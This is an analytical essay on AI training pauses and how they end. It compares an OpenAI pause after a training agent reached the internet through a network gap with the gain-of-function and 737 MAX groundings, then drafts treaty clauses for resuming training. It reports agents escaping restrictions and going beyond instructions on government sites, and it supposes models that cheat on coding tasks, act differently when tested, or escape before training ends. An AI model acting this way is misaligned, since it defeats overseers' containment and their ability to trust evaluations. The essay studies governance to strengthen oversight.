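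Under one of the August safeguards, staff were expected to pause an activity if monitoring raised a highest-priority alert and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got limited access to the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If this was a highest-priority alert, they missed the limit by about two hours. An outside judge could have asked OpenAI in August to run a drill of the pause procedure.

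The incident also undermined the company's safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defences. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI also said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. An outsider with access could check whether the gap was closed, but not whether OpenAI was confident.

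Condon reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Those incidents raised a question about how the agents behaved when they did have internet access, and closing a gap in the network would not answer it.

OpenAI itself produced the evidence for the restart. It had teams of its own AI agents attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape. The company repaired these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting what its agents broke. But "trivially"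 leaves room for routes that a capable model could exploit with effort. An adjudicator would have wanted to know how long the agents attacked the repaired system and what they could still do.

Reports differ on when the incident happened. NDTV gives 2 September, while the OpenAI report quoted by Business Standard gives 20 September. OpenAI's statement, quoted by The Tribune, says work restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits the later date. NDTV's date is probably a typo that dropped the zero from 20. The date matters because an incident on 2 September would mean that the company carried on for weeks before pausing. The 11-day figure may still slightly overstate the pause. If OpenAI decided on the wider halt only on 25 September, as Condon's account suggests, most of its frontier work stopped for about six days.

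OpenAI judged its own evidence for restarting, using an internal sign-off process that it was still revising. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, three days before the restart, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI published its account of the repairs, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training restarted, so an outsider who found a mistake in it could not have prevented the restart. METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their review on 22 October, but the review had ended in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports both publications, so readers could easily mistake the outside review for a check on the restart.

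The restart did not meet the standard OpenAI had set itself that September. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, OpenAI said that decisions about how AI development should proceed need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves".

OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening its containment, and the restart did not depend on solving an alignment subproblem. The training reward had already correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but the agent had done it anyway. In November OpenAI explained that during research it relies heavily on security because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". That is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but a pause that ended only when models stopped trying to get around their restrictions would still have been in force.

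Under the one remaining restriction, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would look like. So OpenAI, which decided when to end the first pause, will also decide when to lift this restriction, and it has not published a test for doing so.

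### Three years without new grants

Some gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains to watch and how to prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

Scientists tried a pause of their own first. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They ended up stopping for a year, and in January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. As at OpenAI, the people who wanted to continue both started and ended the pause.

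The government imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories. The White House and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since let ten of them continue.

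The pause was to last until a broad public deliberation led the government to adopt a new policy on such research. Nobody had to show that the experiments had become safe. The NIH, which funded much of the work, hired a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, which it did in a report of more than a thousand pages. For accidents, Gryphon mostly calculated how much riskier an altered strain would be than a natural one, because there was too little data on laboratory workers' mistakes to support absolute figures. It described the benefits mainly in words, so the government had to weigh relative risks against mostly unquantified benefits.

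Better arithmetic might not have settled the argument. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, had estimated that such work carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, replied that such an accident should happen far less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower figure is more than three million times his. The two sides disagreed about whether past accidents in other laboratories were a good guide to the risk in Fouchier's, which had extra precautions, and more experiments on viruses would not have resolved that disagreement.

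The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts advising the government, considered the evidence at public meetings. The National Academies held two symposia where supporters and critics could argue. Anyone could object, but nobody outside government could block the outcome. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments needed extra review before funding, and that the government should not fund some experiments at all. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the health department adopted a review framework, and the NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted three years and two months.

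Under the framework, the NIH referred a proposal to a departmental review group if it expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

*Science* reported in February 2019 that the group had approved two influenza projects without announcing it. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in *The Washington Post* that the department was keeping the reviews secret. Only a handful of projects ever reached the group, because the NIH, which funded the research, decided what to refer. The eight criteria, however strict, had little effect on proposals it did not refer. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not set a standard for when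 research was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen.

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered officials to suspend dangerous government-funded gain-of-function research, at least until they had replaced that policy. This pause was over much the same question as the first, which had ended more than seven years earlier.

### Twenty months on the ground

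Two almost new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing wrote new software. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency judged that the instructions would keep the risk acceptable until the fix was ready. The second crash came three months later. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union the next day and the FAA on the 13th.

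Boeing had done much of the work of certifying the MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. These employees know the design better than officials do, and people make the same argument for letting AI developers judge their own models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined this arrangement. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, which Boeing had made more powerful during development, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the checks.

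Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots in both crashes had to deal with those alarms too.

The multinational team reviewed how the FAA had originally approved the aircraft but did not rule on the repair. Boeing designed the repair and supplied much of the evidence. FAA engineers checked it, and FAA pilots flew the aircraft. In June 2019, FAA pilots found a different fault in the flight computer during simulator tests, and Boeing had to redesign more of the system. The finished software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each event, and never pushes harder than a pilot can pull back.

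Boeing kept predicting that the MAX would soon return to service. In December 2019 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, told the company's chief executive that its schedule was unrealistic, and Boeing dismissed the chief executive less than two weeks later. The FAA published its proposed requirements in August 2020 and received more than 200 comments. It lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but kept for itself the final inspection of each new MAX, a job Boeing's staff had previously done.

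Other regulators made their own decisions. In September 2019 the European Union's aviation agency set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again: the agency had to approve Boeing's changes itself instead of relying on the FAA, complete its own broader review, and understand both accidents well enough, and crews had to be properly trained. It also flew its own tests. Brazil cleared the aircraft a week after the United States, and Canada, the European Union and Britain did so in January 2021. China published its conditions for a return in December 2021, and its airlines carried no passengers on the MAX until January 2023. Trade disputes between the United States and China may explain part of that delay, so it is poor evidence that Chinese engineers had found something the others missed.

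Relatives of the victims argued that the FAA was clearing the aircraft too soon. Flyers Rights, a passenger group, sued for the technical documents behind the clearance so its own experts could check them. The FAA withheld much of the material as Boeing's confidential information, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2023. The public had been able to comment on the repair without seeing all the evidence for it.

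In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The cause was missing bolts, unrelated to MCAS. The regulators had ruled on the flight controls, which gave no assurance that Boeing's factory was assembling the aircraft correctly.

### A broken part, a balance of risks and a model

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | Boeing 737 MAX, from 2019 |
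|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the pause | The company | The US government, through its funding | National and European regulators |
| What ended it | A closed gap and further attacks on the company's own defences | A new government policy | An approved repair and new training for pilots |
| Who produced the evidence | OpenAI's staff and AI agents | Gryphon Scientific, hired by the NIH | Boeing, with the regulators' own tests |
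| Who ruled | OpenAI | The White House, the health department and the NIH | Each regulator for its own airspace |
| Who could object before the end | No outsider with a formal role | Anyone, at public meetings | Anyone, in written comments; foreign regulators could refuse to follow |
| How long it lasted | 11 days | Three years and two months | 20 months in the United States, 22 in the European Union, almost 33 in China |

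The aviation regulators had the easiest question to answer. Investigators had recovered the flight recorders and knew which sensor had failed and what the software had done next, so the FAA could feed the same wrong reading into the new software and see whether the nose went down. OpenAI could run a similar test on the gap in its network. There is no equivalent test for a claim that a model has no tendency to subvert its developers, because nobody can identify the part that would have to fail. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, while an aircraft does not.

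Regulators also expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish that by flying. By the same rule used for Larkfield's coding tasks, dividing three by the number of trials, it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 2,500 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from how often each part fails and how the failures combine. This can go wrong when someone makes a bad assumption about pilots, as in the MCAS case, but other engineers could find and correct that assumption. A neural network has no comparable list of parts and failure rates. OpenAI concedes in its September guidelines that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability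 brings its own complexity.

The virology pause is closer to alignment in one respect, since experts disagreed enormously about a disaster that had not happened. But officials were asking which experiments were worth their risks, and a government can legitimately answer that by deciding how much risk to accept. The answer did not depend on whether anyone had solved a problem. If a pause on AI training ended the same way, governments could lift it by setting up a review committee while every alignment subproblem remained open. That decision could be defensible, but it should not be reported as a scientific judgment.

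In both older cases, the body that lifted the pause was also judging its own past conduct, since the FAA had certified the MAX and the NIH had funded the virus research. The European regulator was a partial check on the FAA because it could keep the MAX out of European airspace whatever the FAA decided, and Boeing needed the European market. No foreign government had comparable power over OpenAI's training runs in September 2026.

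The FAA could ground the MAX 9 within a day in 2024 because it knew which airlines had the aircraft and could order them to stop flying it. An order like that couldn't stop an escaped virus, or an AI system that had copied itself onto computers its developer didn't control.

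## Writing the rule that turns a verdict into resumption

The people who draft a pause on AI training can decide in advance who will end it, on what evidence and with whose consent. Treaty writers have little practice at this. Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a state can leave before then. If a treaty has no provision for ending it, international law generally requires all parties to agree to end it, so any one of them can keep it in force.

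### What the proposals leave open

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The drafters suggest that the restrictions might end once alignment research has a "years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" and there is an "established consensus" that its methods work on superintelligence. They also list strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project as conditions. They don't say who would count the solved problems or whose agreement would make a consensus.

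These conditions are in the drafters' overview of the agreement, not in the articles on revising and leaving the treaty. Under those articles, the treaty lasts indefinitely, and only an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can amend it. Both countries must agree to any amendment. A technical body can also raise the training limit unless either country vetoes the change. Washington and Beijing could therefore raise the limit a hundredfold without anyone ruling that a problem had been solved, and either could keep the limit in place even after every problem had been solved.

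The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, is one sentence long. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of it. A statement this short can't be expected to name a judge, but a law based on it would need one for each condition. "Not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban.

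Measured public buy-in depends on the question asked, though it sounds easier to measure than scientific consensus. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. That polling measures support for the ban, so to lift it, somebody would have to write a new question, choose which countries to ask and decide what percentage counts as strong buy-in.

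Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, is clearest about who decides. She imagines that the US government has centralized AGI development in one project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume training, the technical teams would need a supermajority of a civilian board of experts to approve their safety case. If the teams couldn't make the case, training would stay paused. She thinks such pauses are likely, because nobody may be able to write a sound safety case for a very advanced model before training it.

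Her board would also set its own pass mark, by deciding how much risk is acceptable. A board under pressure to restart could accept too much, so it would be safer for Congress to fix the number in the law that creates the board. She doesn't say how large the supermajority must be. Since the project is American, the board's approval wouldn't bind any other country.

Finke's recommendation is mostly a timetable. The states would limit training for five years and meanwhile set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the states couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone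 layer, whose parties committed to research before agreeing on binding cuts, but in his version the restrictions apply from the first day.

This is a sensible answer to the difficulty of writing good conditions now, but it postpones the question of who judges. The new organisation would propose the conditions and decide whether anyone had met them. Finke doesn't say who would appoint its staff, or what would happen if the states split evenly over the two-year extension.

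Companies still set conditions that only they can judge. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, to make it safer and better aligned. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by then, a judgment in which nobody outside Anthropic has a say. In the same essay, he proposed a law that would let a regulator ban the release of models that were too dangerous.

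### Does the verdict bind?

A verdict can bind the people who decide on resumption, advise them, or open a vote that they couldn't otherwise hold. Hastings-Woodhouse compares American precedents for the first two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on reactor safety are binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, can only make recommendations, although the Department of Energy must give it access and reply to them. She wants an act of Congress to give the AGI board binding authority, but only over technical safety, so that the board doesn't also decide how to negotiate with China.

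The main objection to a binding verdict is that the panel could be captured. If a panel of nine can restart training by seven votes, a developer that wants to train has to win over only seven people, and it could afford to spend a great deal on them. Governments would care just as much about the outcome, so they would fight over every appointment and probably choose loyal judges over good ones. Safeguards such as random selection and cooling-off periods make the panel harder to capture, but they also make it more valuable to capture, because people trust its verdicts more.

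The opposite objection is that governments will ignore an advisory verdict when it is inconvenient. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, "Governance without enforcement is ignored." An advisory panel can also do harm by lending scientific authority to a decision that leaders already wanted to make. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the US President on nuclear energy, but they weren't full members and couldn't bind it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the panel existed partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's advice on using the bomb against Japan.

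Under a better rule, a rejection would bind everyone, so that no government could restart training on its own scientists' word, while an acceptance would only allow the states to vote on resuming. A developer would then have to convince both the panel and the governments, and states could still refuse for other reasons, such as unemployment. The weakness is that people who want the pause to continue need only three of the nine judges to block a claim, so the appointments office has to look just as hard for conflicts of interest on that side.

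### Vetoes and silence

The more states that can veto a resumption, the less likely it becomes. Finke assumes an agreement among China and NATO's 32 members. If each of the 33 states were 90 per cent likely to approve a sound proposal, and they decided independently, all of them would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. Allies tend to vote together, so the real figure would be higher. Finke allows for the problem of having so many vetoes by suggesting that the agreement of a chosen subset could be enough. If only the United States and China had a veto, the figure would be 81 per cent under the same assumptions.

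Vetoes can also block cautious changes. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limit at once in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either country could therefore use its veto to stop a lower limit from becoming permanent. The emergency power is obviously meant for tightening the limit, but the draft doesn't state this and should.

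The rule must also cover what happens when nobody reaches a verdict. In the MIRI draft, the pause then continues, which favours whoever wants to prolong it. In Finke's timetable, the agreement ends after five years unless the states extend it, which favours whoever wants to train, because they need only refuse an extension. Finke notes that a fixed date would also let developers prepare to expand as soon as the limits ended, and would give lobbyists a date to work towards. Since a wrong restart can be irreversible, the pause should continue by default, but the panel should have a deadline so that nobody can win by stalling.

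The notice period for withdrawal should be longer than that deadline. Finke set the notice period at four months because builders had completed the fastest frontier data centre in about that time, and the signatories would need to keep ahead of an outsider that was catching up. But if a panel took six months to rule, an impatient state could leave and resume training before the ruling. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, which is meant to make it impossible for that state to resume training.

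### What one acceptance is worth

Before anyone tests a claimed solution, the parties should ask how often claims of that kind turn out to be real. Suppose 20 out of 100 such claims are real, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of real solutions and 10 per cent of false ones. The judge will then accept 18 real solutions and 8 false ones. An accepted solution is therefore real with probability 18/26, or about 69 per cent, even though the judge is right nine times out of ten.

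A second judge of the same quality, using independent tests, would accept 16.2 of the 18 real solutions and 0.8 of the 8 false ones. The probability that a solution accepted by both judges is real rises to 16.2/17, about 95 per cent, but 19 per cent of all real solutions now fail at least one of the tests.

The improvement depends on the second judge making different mistakes from the first. If the second judge accepts four of the eight false solutions that the first accepted, the probability that a solution accepted by both is real is 16.2/20.2, or only about 80 per cent. If it accepts nine in ten of them, its acceptance adds nothing, because it accepts real solutions at the same rate.

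| Chance the claim is real before testing | After one acceptance | After two independent acceptances | After two, if half the first judge's false acceptances fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 46% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 94% |

The top row matters because a pause would encourage weak claims. When a large training run depends on a positive verdict, developers will submit methods they would once have kept working on, and a smaller share of submissions will be real solutions. A positive verdict would then be less likely to be correct, even from the same judge applying the same standards.

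### Ten verdicts at once

A treaty that lists ten subproblems needs all ten verdicts to be right. If each is 95 per cent likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each verdict would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to be right.

Correlated errors make this figure look better. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that all ten verdicts are wrong because they rest on the same mistaken assumption, for example that models don't recognise the tests. Otherwise each is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each verdict is still 95 per cent reliable overall, but the chance that all ten are right rises to about 86 per cent.

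But the chance that all ten are wrong rises too, from about one in ten trillion to one in 25. Which figure matters depends on how the solutions fit together. If training is safe only when every one of them works, the correlated case is better. If each is a backup for the others, as when a monitor is meant to catch a model whose training failed, the correlated case is far worse, because the danger is that they all fail together. The parties should therefore ask what assumptions the ten verdicts share before they count the acceptances.

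### Raising the limit in steps

An accepted solution can end the pause in stages. Finke envisages gradual increases in the computing power a developer may use, each with its own condition. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new safety case before and after pre-training, before a company uses the model internally, and whenever the model gets new permissions.

Smaller steps require more verdicts. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's when it grew sixfold. (Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms.) Raising a limit a hundredfold would take seven doublings, four fourfold steps or three sixfold ones. At six months per verdict, that is three and a half years, two years or eighteen months.

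Better algorithms also make a fixed limit looser over time. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs nine times the limit today would fit within it in two years. If the limit were also tripled, a model that needs 27 times the original limit today would fit. The drafters would slow this progress by banning some research. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using a broad set of capability tests to see how much more models could do with the same computation. Such a panel must be able to lower the limit as well as raise it.

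Small steps help if a method fails gradually, but much less if a model behaves well until it can escape and then escapes, because the first sign of trouble may come after the last safe step. The judges would want to test a model from the next step before allowing that step, but the pause forbids anyone to train one. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, so a developer could train one isolated model for the judges alone. A sufficiently capable model might still escape before its training had finished.

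Hardware restrictions could slow a mistaken restart. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose to stop making chips that can train frontier models and to phase out the existing ones, while still making chips that can only run approved models. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train, which would be a natural place to train a test model. After a solution was accepted, manufacturers would have to start making training chips again, and critics could use that time to look for mistakes.

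### Lapse and reopening

If every change to a model ended the verdict, a developer that corrected a typo in its training code would need a new verdict. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes. A verdict could likewise stay in force after changes on an approved list and lapse after any other.

When a verdict lapses, runs that depend on it should stop at the next saved version. The models they have already produced will still exist, and developers can't take back weights they have published. Developers therefore shouldn't publish the weights of a newly permitted model until the judges have looked at the model a second time.

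Reopening an acceptance should be easier than reopening a rejection. If a judge has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false solution, a developer who can submit it to five independent judges has a 41 per cent chance of getting it accepted at least once. With the same 20 per cent starting chance that a claim is real, only about 38 per cent of claims accepted this way would be real. A rejected claim should therefore be reconsidered only if it comes with new evidence or a changed method.

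Anyone with a repeatable test that contradicts an acceptance should be able to suspend that acceptance quickly. But people who want the pause to continue could abuse this power, as Finke worries that someone might stage AI incidents to prevent a relaxation. If ten states could each suspend training for 30 days a year without giving evidence, together they could stop it for 300 days. The evidence has to be specific enough for others to check, and nobody should be able to use the same evidence twice.

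### A specimen clause

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a lawyer who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government complains that the White House Accord relies on the words "believe" and "should". Nobody can break a promise worded that way, so the clause below uses "shall" for every duty. It assumes that the parties have already worded the claims, created an appointments office and required seven votes out of nine for acceptance.

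1. No Party shall permit a training run above the current limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP when this agreement begins.
2. A developer may claim to have solved a problem listed in the Annex, for models trained with up to three times the current limit. Two separately appointed panels shall test the claim in different ways and rule within 180 days. If a panel does not rule in time, its verdict is "not shown" and the appointments office shall replace it within 30 days.
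3. Once both panels have accepted a solution to every listed problem, the Parties shall vote within 60 days on tripling the limit. The limit rises if two-thirds of them agree, including the United States and China. A Party that votes no because it doubts a solution shall name a test that it expects the solution to fail, and the panels shall run that test within 90 days.
4. An acceptance lapses after one year, or when the developer makes a change that the panels have not approved. The developer shall then stop every run that relies on it at the next saved version. No developer shall publish the weights of a model trained under an acceptance until both panels have renewed it.
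5. Any Party or registered evaluator may suspend an acceptance for 30 days by submitting a repeatable test that contradicts it. Unless both panels confirm the acceptance within that time, it lapses. A rejected claim may return only with new evidence or a changed method.
6. A Party may withdraw on 12 months' notice and shall observe the limit until the notice expires.

Both panels wrongly accept Larkfield's claim that its model cheats on fewer than one coding task in 1,000, and the states triple the limit. Four months later, a foreign evaluator finds that the model cheats on 30 of 1,000 tasks in an old programming language. The evaluator suspends the acceptance, and Larkfield stops its run. The panels then repeat the test and let the acceptance lapse. The mistake has allowed four months of training under the higher limit, but nobody outside has been able to download the models.

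The clause works less well if the model cheats only when it believes nobody is testing it. No repeatable test will show this, and the panels may renew the acceptance a year later for the same reason they granted it. Paragraph 5 should therefore also allow authenticated logs from ordinary use as evidence. Nothing in the rule can recover the larger model if it has escaped in the meantime.

**A deadlocked panel.** One panel accepts a claim by eight votes to one. The other splits five to four and keeps asking for more tests until its 180 days run out. Its verdict then becomes "not shown", and a new panel has another 180 days, so Larkfield may wait 390 days in all. That is slow but tolerable, and nobody has gained permission to train by delaying.

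Paragraph 4 has a worse problem than the deadlock. If the panels accept the ten listed solutions two months apart, the first few acceptances will have lapsed by the time the tenth comes, 18 months after the first, so the states might never get to vote. The drafters could fix this by starting the one-year period when the limit rises and having the panels repeat the main tests on all ten solutions together just before the vote.

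China could vote to reject the verdict and name a test, then vote no again after Larkfield's model passes it. The clause permits this because neither great power is likely to sign an agreement that could force it to let the other train. Other governments can at least see from the test result that China's objection is no longer the one it gave. The United States can then give notice to withdraw, and both sides have a year to negotiate.

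A state that rejects a negative ruling is harder to deal with. Suppose the panels rule Larkfield's claim "not shown" and the United States lets the company train anyway. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can call for sanctions or require a state to give up AI hardware, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States could veto a finding against itself. China could still take what the draft calls protective actions, which go as far as sabotage and military strikes on data centres. In the more pessimistic case that Finke assumes, the main penalty would be damage to America's reputation.

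The drafters should take away the vote of any state accused of breaking the limit. With a Council of two, that would leave China as the only judge of the United States, which the US government would never accept. The MIRI draft allows the Council to add members, and it would need to add several before this clause took effect.
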